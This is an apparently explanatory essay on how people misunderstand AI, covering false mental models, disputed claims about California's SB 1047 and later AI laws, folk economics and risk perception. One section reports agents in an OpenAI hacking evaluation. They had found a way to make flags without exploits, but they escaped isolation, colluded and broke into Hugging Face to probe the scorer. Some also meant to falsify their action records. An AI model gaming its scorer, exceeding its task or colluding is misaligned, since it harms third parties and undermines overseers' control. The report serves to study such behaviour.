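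The mechanism video did not reliably lower the ratings compared with no video, possibly because the emotional and physiological ratings had little room to fall. In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people, who also answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious chatbot. The companion video had the same effect on beliefs as before, and people who had watched the mechanism video were less likely to rely on chatbot answers that contradicted themselves. Explaining how AI works may therefore make people more careful users even when it doesn't change what they think AI is. The researchers measured all this soon after the videos, so it is not known whether the effects lasted beyond the session.

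### How a false picture changes a judgement of danger

A mental model is a person's picture of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. Two false mental models of AI start from opposite assumptions but often lead people to the same reassuring conclusion about its risks.

If a chatbot followed a script, someone would have written every harmful thing it did, on purpose or by mistake, and the company could make it safe by finding and deleting those lines. The person who told Rethink Priorities that AI "will only do as programed" seems to have pictured something like this. If an AI system were a kind of person, it would need a human motive to do harm, such as hatred, greed or a wish to be free. Marc Andreessen's argument that AI has no goals because it isn't alive rests on a similar assumption.

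People who fear AI can make the same mistakes. Those who think AI follows a script may suspect that a company has secretly programmed it to do harm, and those who think of it as a person may expect it to resent its makers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets.

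METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents were trying to achieve. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the work with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. ExploitGym's developers estimate that they unintentionally included about 30–40% of target programs that can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents stuck on these impossible exercises began looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway.

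Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any exercise without breaking into anything. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would check how they got the flag. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. According to METR, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

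Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, lists lesser reasons that agents gave in their written reasoning, such as finding solutions to particular exercises and obtaining shared infrastructure. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, and METR found that they joined partly because it would help the other agents. Many were interested in falsifying the record of their own actions to fool the scorer, but they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

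These conclusions have limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which decided what they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, most far too long for a person to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, to analyse them. METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what drives its behaviour. Still, the agents' messages and most of their projects fit the same explanation, which makes it more credible than their stated reasons alone would.

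The agents attacked Hugging Face despite instructions to use only the specified weakness and a warning that other approaches would fail. Someone who believes AI systems follow a script would wrongly conclude that a person at OpenAI had ordered the attack, or had written a faulty command that a programmer could now remove. OpenAI's staff still share responsibility, because they ran a test with impossible exercises and failed to keep the agents apart. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may help explain why they cooperated so readily.

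No line of code contains the attack, so deleting a line would not prevent another attack. OpenAI has deactivated the internal model that accounted for most of the activity. About 5% of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, although OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test. To make such behaviour less likely, developers have to change how they train, contain and monitor their models. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

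Someone who thinks an AI model is a database would look for stored instructions and want them erased. The models had presumably learned about hacking from text, so removing some of that text from training might make a future model less capable. But stored instructions would not explain how the agents spent days dividing up work, testing ideas and building on each other's results.

The agents had a goal in the sense that a chess program has one, which was to get a passing score. Someone who thinks of AI systems as people might look for a grudge against Hugging Face or a desire to escape, but Greenblatt lists neither among the reasons for the agents' behavior. Some people might assume such a motive anyway and conclude that AI systems have turned on us. Others might conclude that agents without malice are harmless, but pursuing a passing score was enough to lead these agents to obtain a company's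 private records.

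## Mistaken claims about what AI laws require

Claims about an AI law should be easier to check than claims about what an AI system will do, because the law's text is public. But few people read bills, and bills change on their way through a legislature. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) shows that California's legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024. A statement about the bill could be accurate in April and false by 29 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

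Two days before the veto, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). It accused the bill's opponents of misrepresenting how confident developers had to be that a model was safe, whether they could go to prison for a mistake, whether they needed a "kill switch", and whether the bill applied to small companies. The successive versions of the bill mostly support Brookings, but some opponents had better grounds for their claims than Brookings acknowledged, and supporters also made false statements.

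### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed duties on the developers of "covered models". Until 2027, these were models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The most advanced models of mid-2024 had used roughly a tenth of that computing power. A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

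The duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from an AI model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, write a safety protocol, and publish the protocol with trade secrets removed. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent this. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and let employees warn the authorities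 without punishment. It did not need a licence or the state's permission to train or release a model.

California's attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million, and 30% for later violations. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, for which the text did not require any harm. Brookings overlooked this when it wrote that the attorney general could sue only after a critical harm had occurred or become imminent.

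The four disputed provisions changed as follows:

| Provision | 16 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence about safety | To gain an exemption, "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Perjury | Certificates signed under penalty of perjury | The same | Signed statements, with no perjury clause |
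| Shutdown | Copies on computers in the control or possession of "a person" | "A covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance, at any cost | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or fine-tuning with 3 × 10²⁵ operations at any cost | The same, but fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million |

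### How certain developers had to be

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) claimed that developers would have to "prove" that nobody could possibly use their models for the dangerous purposes listed in the bill. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, called this one of two false claims that dominated the firm's campaign. In August, the National Venture Capital Association similarly objected that developers would have to certify a model as "entirely free of potential hazards", even if somebody later removed all its protections (NVCA, 2024).

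No version of the bill required proof. Under the 16 April text, a developer could claim an exemption from most of the duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A developer that couldn't meet this standard could still train the model if it followed the safety rules. On 5 June the California Legislature changed the standard to "reasonable assurance" and added that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The bill included that sentence when a16z made its claim. The final version required "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence cases.

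Lovely went too far in the other direction by writing that the bill had "only ever" asked for reasonable assurance, since the April text was stricter. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, made the same mistake in May 2024 in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* He wrote that a developer could qualify for the exemption by giving reasonable assurance, but legislators didn't adopt that wording until about a month later.

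The California Chamber of Commerce correctly objected that developers had to decide whether a model qualified for the exemption before training it, but could test it only after training. The Chamber wrongly concluded that the bill would stop companies from training frontier models, even though the exemption was optional. The Assembly's privacy committee agreed that the rule made little sense and removed the exemption in June.

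The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an official analysis that strongly favoured the bill, also pointed out that the original developer would remain responsible for a released model until somebody else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the original computing power. The committee wasn't sure that anyone could guarantee a model's safety for all fine-tuning below that threshold. According to leaked figures, GPT-4's original training used about 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI reported that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after roughly 200,000, or one token for every 65 million in the original training.

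The venture capitalists were wrong about the bill's text, but they had noticed a problem that its supporters also recognised. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee anything. Courts would have had to decide which precautions were reasonable for a model that strangers could alter cheaply, and no one knew how they would rule.

### Perjury and prison

Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported on a letter from start-up founders, organised by the start-up investor Y Combinator, which warned that under SB 1047 developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group, went further, claiming that the bill's new Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" and could "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing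 AI research".

Both claims were false. The bill did require a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. But perjury in California means wilfully stating something one knows to be untrue, so an officer who honestly underestimated a danger would not have committed perjury. The Frontier Model Division could review certificates, issue guidance and charge fees, but it had no power to arrest anyone.

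a16z had used more careful wording, saying that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability". That was literally true while the perjury clause remained, though it left out that the crime was lying. In a letter to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) conceded that he was "generally correct" about perjury requiring purposeful conduct. The firm's remaining objection was that officers would have to swear to judgements about the size of future risks, and could face prosecution if they left out some unlikely disaster.

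This objection has some force, because prosecutors can accuse people who are later acquitted, and an anxious lawyer might tell a company to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less useful. Mowshowitz replied that California prosecuted only a handful of people for perjury in 2022. That suggests a prosecution would have been unlikely, but it doesn't change what the law would have allowed. An early version of the bill had also protected developers who made a good-faith error about the exemption and reported it in time. That protection disappeared in June along with the exemption, although an honest error still wasn't perjury.

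TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that legislators removed the perjury clause in August, one of several changes Anthropic had requested. Anyone who repeated the prison claim after that was referring to a clause that was no longer in the bill. Companies would still have had to submit signed statements, and Brookings noted that they would have faced ordinary civil liability for lying to the government.

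### The "kill switch"

A developer can shut down a model on its own computers but not copies that other people have downloaded. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the shutdown requirement would therefore destroy open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, claimed that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models".

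Ball's claim was false because the bill applied only to models above its thresholds, and no existing open model was above them. Li's is harder to judge. Brookings considered it ambiguous whether she had misrepresented the bill, but wrote that versions before June had "unambiguously" required shutdown only where the developer controlled the model. The April text does not support this. It defined a full shutdown as stopping all copies on computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". Mowshowitz took "a person" to mean the developer, as the drafters probably intended, but the definition could cover almost any computer, since almost every computer belongs to somebody.

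On 5 June, legislators replaced "a person" with the model's developer or a company that runs a large computing cluster. On 20 June, they introduced a new ambiguity. The revised definition limited the shutdown of "derivatives", which included unmodified copies, to those under the developer's control, but it also listed "a covered model" without that limit. The Assembly committee told the open-source community that it could "rest easy", and Wiener wrote on 1 July that the amended rule was "crystal clear", but legislators still needed to add the words "controlled by a developer" in August.

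Li spoke out between those two amendments. Her concern had some basis because the clause was badly drafted, but she chose the harsher reading and ignored the evidence that the drafters meant something else. The claim was false after August.

SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care might have affected open models more than its shutdown rule would have. Brookings noted that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a model was dangerous without its safeguards, a jury might have decided that releasing it for anyone to download was careless. When Wiener gave assurances that the bill did nothing to stifle open source, he was therefore predicting how courts and companies would behave.

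### Which developers the bill covered

Li also warned that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" would have to predict every possible use of their models. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, similarly claimed that new developers would face severe penalties. Brookings called this perhaps the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill. The final version of the bill would have imposed no duties on someone building an app on top of ChatGPT or a student training a small model.

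There was more reason for concern in April, when the bill had no cost threshold and covered any model that performed as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. As computing became cheaper, a small company could eventually have built such a model. The $100 million threshold, added on 5 June, largely resolved this concern.

a16z objected in August that the bill still applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings listed this among the misrepresentations, but the firm was right on this narrow point. The text had a computing threshold for fine-tuning and no cost threshold. In practice the difference was small at first. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, the 3 × 10²⁵ operations needed to cross the line would cost about $30 million. Legislators added the $10 million threshold later that month.

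The firm's letter then made two false claims. It warned that in practice the bill would apply to "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way". In fact the bill applied to those who had trained a covered model or had fine-tuned one past the threshold. The letter also stated that at least three existing models exceeded the fine-tuning threshold, and named Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1-405B. Their developers had used that much computing power to train them from scratch, but the lower threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered.

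Another industry group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), wrote that developers would be liable for "any potential harm" from a model built on theirs, whatever a third party had done to it. Developers did have to take reasonable care over derivatives, but the final text excluded harm that the developer had not caused or materially enabled. The text also seems to have contained a drafting error that helped developers. Read literally, it treated a copy that somebody had fine-tuned for less than $10 million as neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one.

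### What supporters got wrong

On 1 July, Wiener (2024) replied to the investors in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He correctly rejected the claim about jail, but several of his own statements do not match the bill's text either.

He wrote that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. The June version let the attorney general seek a civil penalty without any catastrophe. Even the final version allowed penalties for an injury or property damage, which might be much less severe than a catastrophe.

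He also wrote that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups", but it had no exemption for start-ups. Coverage depended on how much a developer spent on training a model, and a young company with rich investors could spend more than $100 million. a16z replied that several companies it had funded had raised more than that. Those companies wouldn't necessarily have been covered, since they might not have spent that much on computing power for one model, but their fundraising does show that "start-up" was a poor description of who was exempt.

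Y Combinator had argued that companies would leave California because the bill would not apply elsewhere. Wiener answered that it applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters were. He was right that a company could not have avoided the bill by moving its headquarters. But as a16z pointed out, the bill did not mention doing business in California. Its definition of a developer had no geographical limit, although a court would probably have required some connection with the state.

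The Assembly committee began its attempt "to set the record straight" by declaring that the requirements were "not onerous", which is an opinion about costs. Mowshowitz denied that the bill created a new regulatory agency, arguing that the Frontier Model Division would sit inside an existing department. But the April text required developers to implement the Division's guidance on safety, so the phrase he was disputing, "a new regulatory entity", was a fair description.

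Some errors came from reading an old version of the bill. U.S. House Democrats who opposed it claimed that it would force developers to follow testing guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, had not yet written. *Setting the Record Straight*, a defense of the bill, replied that it had no such requirement and that the agency had published relevant guidance in July. The April version had required developers to "implement" the guidance, but the reply was correct by August, when they only had to "consider" it. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) later acknowledged that amendments had improved the bill, but still objected to its basic approach.

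### Objections that were not misreadings

Many objections did not rely on false claims about the text. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, argued that governments should regulate harmful applications of AI rather than the general-purpose technology. This is a disagreement about where to regulate, and Brookings acknowledged it as genuine.

In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2024) distinguished between releasing a model, which means giving other people its weights and code, and deploying it, which means running it as part of a working system such as ChatGPT. He argued that the law should regulate deployment, because weights are only a list of numbers and can't hurt anybody until someone deploys them. A rule on release would barely affect companies such as OpenAI, which mostly deploy their models without releasing them, but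 it could stop open-source developers from publishing large models.

Howard used Qwen 2 to illustrate how little control a developer keeps over a model after releasing it. The Chinese model described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China. Other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time, and the new version called Taiwan a sovereign state. Under the proposal he was discussing, the original developer would have remained responsible until someone had fine-tuned the model with 25% of the original computing power.

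Howard also identified an ambiguity in the bill's definition of an AI model, which referred to outputs that can "influence physical or virtual environments". He thought this might exclude base models, which have had only the first stage of training. If so, the bill would have covered hardly any large models. He later added that, according to the Assembly committee, the drafters had meant the definition to describe systems, and that the wording was a mistake.

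Howard's proposal is weak in one respect, because release may be the developer's last chance to prevent harm. A criminal who downloads a dangerous model and runs it at home is unlikely to comply with rules on deployment. Howard could reply that the criminal is already breaking other laws, and that open models help far more people than they harm. Choosing between these positions requires estimating how dangerous future models will be and how much good open access does. His claim that a broader version of the bill would "entirely block" large open-source models was also a forecast, and some companies might have tested their models and released them anyway.

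Predictions about California's economy belong in the same category. The venture capital association warned that even a slight migration of start-ups out of California could reduce the state's tax revenue. Wiener replied that people always predict an exodus when California regulates something and that "it never works out that way". Neither could cite a fact that settled what companies would do, because the law had never taken effect. The dispute still became bitter, and Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is" and compared it to the gang war in *West Side Story*.

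In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Neither camp had emphasised this argument. Since he objected to the bill's narrow scope, he evidently did not believe that it covered every novice programmer.

### Rules adopted in California, New York and Europe

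SB 1047 never became law, so a description of it is a poor guide to what California requires. The state's frontier AI law is SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Like SB 1047, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it has no $100 million threshold for training costs. Its most demanding duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

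SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they assess and manage risk. As signed, it did not require them to build in a shutdown capability or hire an outside auditor. Critics who say it forces a kill switch on open models have confused it with SB 1047, the vetoed bill, as have supporters who say it makes companies prove their models safe before release.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, similarly requires companies to publish safety plans, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Neither state's law requires a company to get a licence before it trains a model.

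The European Union's AI Act has a lower computing threshold, 10²⁵ operations, but also imposes duties on developers of models below it. The developer of any general-purpose model must adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the material used in training. Most must also keep technical documentation, though the Act partly exempts open-source models. The law presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", though its developer can contest this. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

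The terms "high-risk" and "systemic risk" in the EU AI Act are easy to confuse. "High-risk" mainly describes AI systems used for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants, while "systemic risk" describes the most capable general-purpose models. A headline about changes to the rules for high-risk AI may therefore have nothing to do with frontier models. The Act doesn't ban models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations or require official approval before their release.

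The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. It may influence what companies do, but it is not a statute, so it is a mistake to cite it as proof that federal law now regulates frontier AI.

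## How intuitions about AI differ from those about markets and other technologies

A false belief about SB 1047 often had an identifiable source, such as an out-of-date draft or a lobbyist's letter, and anyone could correct it by reading the final bill. Mistakes about the economy are harder to trace. People who have never studied economics tend to make the same ones about trade, prices and profits. If untrained intuition misleads people about markets, it might mislead them about AI too, although AI is arguably easier to understand intuitively.

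### Folk-economic beliefs

*Folk-economic beliefs* (Boyer and Petersen, 2017; reprinted with a new introduction in Boyer's *How People Think about the Economy*, 2021) proposes an evolutionary explanation for folk-economic beliefs, which are beliefs about the economy common among people with no training in economics. Boyer and Petersen doubt that ignorance alone explains these beliefs. Ignorance should produce vague or random opinions, like most people's opinions about quantum mechanics, but opinions about the economy go wrong in particular directions.

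Boyer and Petersen argue that people evolved specialised mental systems because small bands of foragers had to share food, choose partners and spot cheats. Each system works automatically and responds only to certain information, much as the system for recognising faces responds to a cartoon with two eyes and a mouth, so news about the economy can trigger a system that evolved for dealing with neighbours.

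| Folk-economic belief | Mental systems that may make it convincing |
|---|---|
| International trade enriches one country at another's expense | Coalition psychology |
| Immigrants steal jobs | Coalition psychology and free-rider detection |
| Immigrants abuse the welfare system | Coalition psychology and free-rider detection |
| Welfare programmes are necessary, but scroungers abuse them | Free-rider detection and communal sharing |
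| Markets are bad for society | Partner choice |
| The profit motive harms general welfare | Partner choice |
| Labour is the source of value | Ownership |
| Price regulation has its intended effects | Free-rider detection, with no system that keeps track of supply |

Coalition psychology leads people to see a rival group's gain as their own group's loss, so Americans who read that China is selling them more goods may feel that a rival is getting stronger. Free-rider detection is the tendency to notice people who take a benefit without contributing to it. Newcomers to a group look like free riders because they enjoy what others have built, which may be why people accuse immigrants both of taking jobs and of living on unemployment benefits.

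Intuitions about fairness come from partner choice. In a small group, someone who received too small a share could work with somebody else, so people came to expect rewards in proportion to contributions. They also came to prefer partners whose reputation they knew and to avoid partners much more powerful than themselves, whereas a supermarket chain is much more powerful than its customers and lacks a reputation they know.

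The belief about price regulation arises partly because these systems leave out how prices affect supply. A landlord who raises the rent without improving the flat looks like a cheat, and a rent cap looks like the remedy, but this intuition ignores the flats that owners might stop letting at the lower price. Ignoring such effects rarely caused problems for foragers, because how they divided one catch had little effect on whether they hunted again.

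Boyer and Petersen don't try to show that the eight beliefs are false, and a folk-economic belief isn't necessarily a misconception. Some people do cheat the welfare system, and economists disagree about how much rent control reduces the supply of housing.

The evidence for the theory is strongest on welfare. In one series of experiments, participants confused lazy welfare recipients with everyday cheats when recalling them, and unlucky recipients with people who return favours. In another, Scandinavians and Americans gave the same answers about particular recipients after reading two sentences about them, although the two populations usually disagree about the welfare state. But Boyer and Petersen acknowledge that nobody had directly tested their explanations for distrust of markets and faith in regulation.

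Johnson (2018), in *Why Do People Believe in a Zero-Sum Economy?*, disputed the claim that coalition psychology explains why people see trade as zero-sum. If it did, Americans should object to imports from Thailand but not to imports from Iowa. In Johnson's experiments, people thought that Arizona lost out when its residents bought shoes from Iowa, though less than when the shoes came from Thailand. They made the same mistake about individuals. When Sally bought a shirt from Tony's store for $30, many thought Tony had gained at her expense, and this belief was no stronger when the seller was foreign.

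Money is another difficulty for the evolutionary account. Foragers had no currency, so instincts inherited from them should lead people to think that a country trading paper money for shoes benefits more than the country selling them. People think the seller benefits more. People also often thought that neither neighbour gained from swapping soy sauce for vinegar. Johnson suggests that people value money above the things it buys and forget to consider why the buyer wanted them.

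Later work supports both suggestions. *Win–win denial* (Johnson, Zhang and Keil, 2021) reported four main studies and eight further ones in which people consistently thought buyers less likely to benefit than sellers. An earlier version of the paper, *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking*, found that such beliefs became much weaker when the researchers gave people reasons for the exchange. This suggests that a mistake can be both widespread and fairly easy to correct.

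Some of these mistakes are very large. The Washington Post/Kaiser Family Foundation/Harvard University's *Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy* (1996) compared the two groups' beliefs. According to *The Worst Economists in the World*, which quotes a review by Amit Bhattacharjee and Jason Dana, the public put the average profit margin of American corporations at 46.7%, but the true figure that year was 3%. Some respondents may have been thinking of the markup on a single product, though that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

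The same review reports that 73% of the public blamed a rise in petrol prices on oil companies' pursuit of profit, while 85% of economists attributed it to supply and demand. The public's view here is less clearly a misconception. Companies always pursue profit, so the motive alone can't explain why prices rose when they did, but a company with few competitors can take more advantage of a shortage. *Bridging the Gap between the Public's and Economists' Views of the Economy* (Blendon, 1997) found that ordinary Americans had a bleaker view than economists of how the average family had fared.

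### Why AI might be the easier case

The argument for trusting lay intuition more about AI than about markets has four steps:

1. Market prices result from millions of separate decisions that nobody plans, so intuitions about persons mislead people about markets.
2. Those intuitions evolved for dealing with agents, which pursue goals and adjust their behaviour to reach them. They include a wariness of strangers powerful enough to exploit us.
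3. A capable AI system behaves in some ways like an agent.
4. Wariness of powerful strangers therefore suits AI better than it suits markets.

This is an argument by analogy. Researchers have measured some of what it assumes but have not tested its conclusion. A test would have to score the same people's intuitions about both subjects against known answers, which don't yet exist for the most serious risks from AI.

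Johnson's results weaken the explanation that people misjudge markets because markets are impersonal. Sally and Tony are two identifiable people making a simple deal, which evolved intuitions should handle well, yet people still misjudge who gains from it. Impersonality therefore can't be the only problem, and people won't necessarily judge a subject better because it resembles a person.

The idea that people are wary of powerful partners comes from the untested part of Boyer and Petersen's theory. They used it to explain why shoppers see corporations as exploitative, even though customers' combined choices influence what corporations charge. Nothing similar would restrain an AI system that had escaped its developers' control, so wariness of such a system would be sensible if one existed.

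There is better evidence that AI systems can behave like agents, as the OpenAI models did when they broke into Hugging Face. But an AI system can run as a thousand copies at once, unlike any stranger a foraging band could have met. People's intuitions may not account for facts about copying, training or speed, just as they seem not to account for the supply of flats.

People also see agents where there are none. Some psychologists think we treat "the economy" and "the free market" as beings with a will of their own. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a short video was enough to make people attribute more of a mind to language models. If people see minds this readily, their feeling that an AI system has one is weak evidence of how it will behave.

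Seeing a mind in a machine does not always make people wary of it. Dong, Conway and colleagues, in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, cite research in which customers trusted humanlike robots more, and in which people preferred AI systems that showed warmth to ones that showed competence. *Why don't people like markets?* suggests that people may be more willing to trust processes that seem to have an agent behind them, which would help explain why people who fear markets often favour state intervention. People's intuitions could therefore be least accurate about AI systems with a friendly manner.

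Fears about jobs may owe more to folk economics than to any insight about agents. "AI will take our jobs", like "immigrants take our jobs", seems obvious to someone who thinks the number of jobs is fixed. *The Worst Economists in the World* notes that 40% of Americans worked in food production at the start of the twentieth century, compared with less than 2% today, and the other 38% did not stay unemployed. Zero-sum thinking probably contributes to these fears, although the experiments on Sally and Tony did not ask about AI. Coalition psychology may also encourage people to see any Chinese advance in AI as an American loss.

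The narrowest version of the argument is the most convincing. People have good reason to watch a powerful system that pursues goals, and they can recognize this without a degree. But their intuition gives them no special ability to estimate the chance of a catastrophe or predict what will happen to wages.

### Whether economics makes people worse at judging AI

According to an opposite argument, learning economics can damage a person's judgement about future AI that could do whatever an ambitious adult can do, including research and running a company. The damage would come from four habits of thought that serve economists well in other cases.

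Economists usually divide the inputs to production into labour (people's work) and capital, which includes machines and buildings. Capital sits idle until somebody uses it, but an AI system that could start a company and learn new skills would be able to work on its own. In that respect it would resemble a skilled immigrant more than a tractor. An economist who classes it as capital may assume that it will make workers more productive, as many machines have done, without considering what happens if it can do the work without them.

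Economists also expect markets to stabilize. They teach that a growing population doesn't run out of useful work, because extra people bring extra demand, and that manufactured goods tend to get cheaper as companies make more of them and gain experience. An AI worker would be both a worker and a manufactured good. Suppose one costs $10,000 a year to make and run and does work worth $30,000. If neither figure changed, each worker's earnings could pay for three AI workers the next year, so one would become 243 after five years and 59,049 after ten. The growth would end when something such as electricity ran short, or when further work was no longer worth its cost.

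The habit of looking for gains from trade could also mislead. Economists correct the lay belief that one side of a voluntary exchange must lose, but their lesson depends on neither side being able to simply take what it wants. Shopkeepers and customers trade peacefully partly because the law protects what each owns. An AI system that no court or police force could restrain would have less reason to trade, so the layperson's fear of a stronger party would be closer to the truth.

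Economists tend to judge a technology by its effects on growth, wages and employment. Those figures could look healthy even while people were losing control of their affairs. A forecast that AI will raise growth could be accurate without addressing the fear of sharing the planet with something faster and more capable than humans.

Much of this is a complaint about some economists rather than economics itself. The concept of human capital, meaning people's skills, already blurs the line between labour and capital. Economists can also divide production into physical work and information processing, regardless of whether a person or a machine does them. The AI worker example relies on ordinary economic reasoning. An economist would add that employers won't pay a person much more than $10,000 for work that an AI worker does equally well for that price, a point that someone without training in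 economics might miss.

An economist can also ask who would buy all this output, since an AI worker doesn't need a car or a holiday. One answer is that people already spend fortunes on ambitious projects such as rockets, and AI systems could work on similar projects, such as curing cancer. That answer holds only if whoever controls the money keeps wanting such projects. The example of the AI worker assumed that there would be demand for the output.

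Many economists seem to doubt that such AI will exist within a decade, but so do many academics in other fields, so economics courses are an unlikely cause. To show that the courses do harm, researchers would have to compare students' judgements before and after a course. So far the argument rests on impressions of what particular economists say. But it is right that reasoning from past machines is risky, because they all needed people to direct them.

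### A market argument for fearing an AI race

Economics can also give reasons for alarm. James Miller, an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, argues in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* that markets are probably leading humanity towards an AI system that nobody can control.

Markets usually put self-interest to good use, as when a baker makes better bread to win customers. They do this less well when a business harms outsiders, which economists call an externality. Neighbours can negotiate with a noisy bakery, and a government can deal with smoke that drifts across a city. If the smoke harms the entire world, governments have to cooperate, and if the harm comes decades later, today's politicians gain little by preventing it. Miller thinks the existential risk from AI combines all these difficulties with disagreement about whether the harm is real.

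Competition then discourages everyone from stopping. If a company slows down, a rival may overtake it, and if a researcher resigns, the company will probably hire a replacement. Miller concludes that companies could continue towards extinction even if everyone involved foresaw it and would give up a lot of money to make it less likely.

This argument describes how markets would handle such a danger, and Miller says it is addressed to people who already believe AI is dangerous in this way. A reader objected that the reasoning fits a researcher better than a chief executive, who could stop spending the company's money on more capable models and presumably wants to survive. The chief executive still can't stop rivals, but one large company slowing down would have more effect than one researcher resigning.

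Miller tentatively suggests letting AI companies agree among themselves to slow down. Adam Smith warned that people in the same trade seldom meet without conspiring against the public, and the proposal would use that tendency. Another reader pointed out that each company would have a strong incentive to break the agreement. Miller also concedes that the companies might become too powerful.

An untrained person who thinks greed makes AI companies reckless would reach much the same conclusion as Miller, and more quickly. But the same belief would lead that person to distrust a baker, whose greed produces better bread. Unlike the folk belief about profit, Miller's reasoning explains why competition might be dangerous in one industry and useful in another.

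### Dread, novelty and other technologies

Psychologists have measured fears of technology for decades. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues set out the psychometric paradigm, a survey method that explains perceived risk by the qualities people see in a hazard. Respondents judge, for example, whether a hazard is new, whether people can control their exposure to it, and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once. Researchers average the answers for each hazard and have often reduced the patterns they find to two dimensions, "dread" and "unknown".

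In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 possible sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. Nine psychometric questions explained 81.8% of the variation in how risky people thought these were on average. Most of the pattern lay along a single dimension related to dread and deadly consequences. Novelty was at least as closely related to that dimension as to the second, so dread and the unknown were not clearly separate. Adding data on which words people associate with each other raised the explained variation to 91%.

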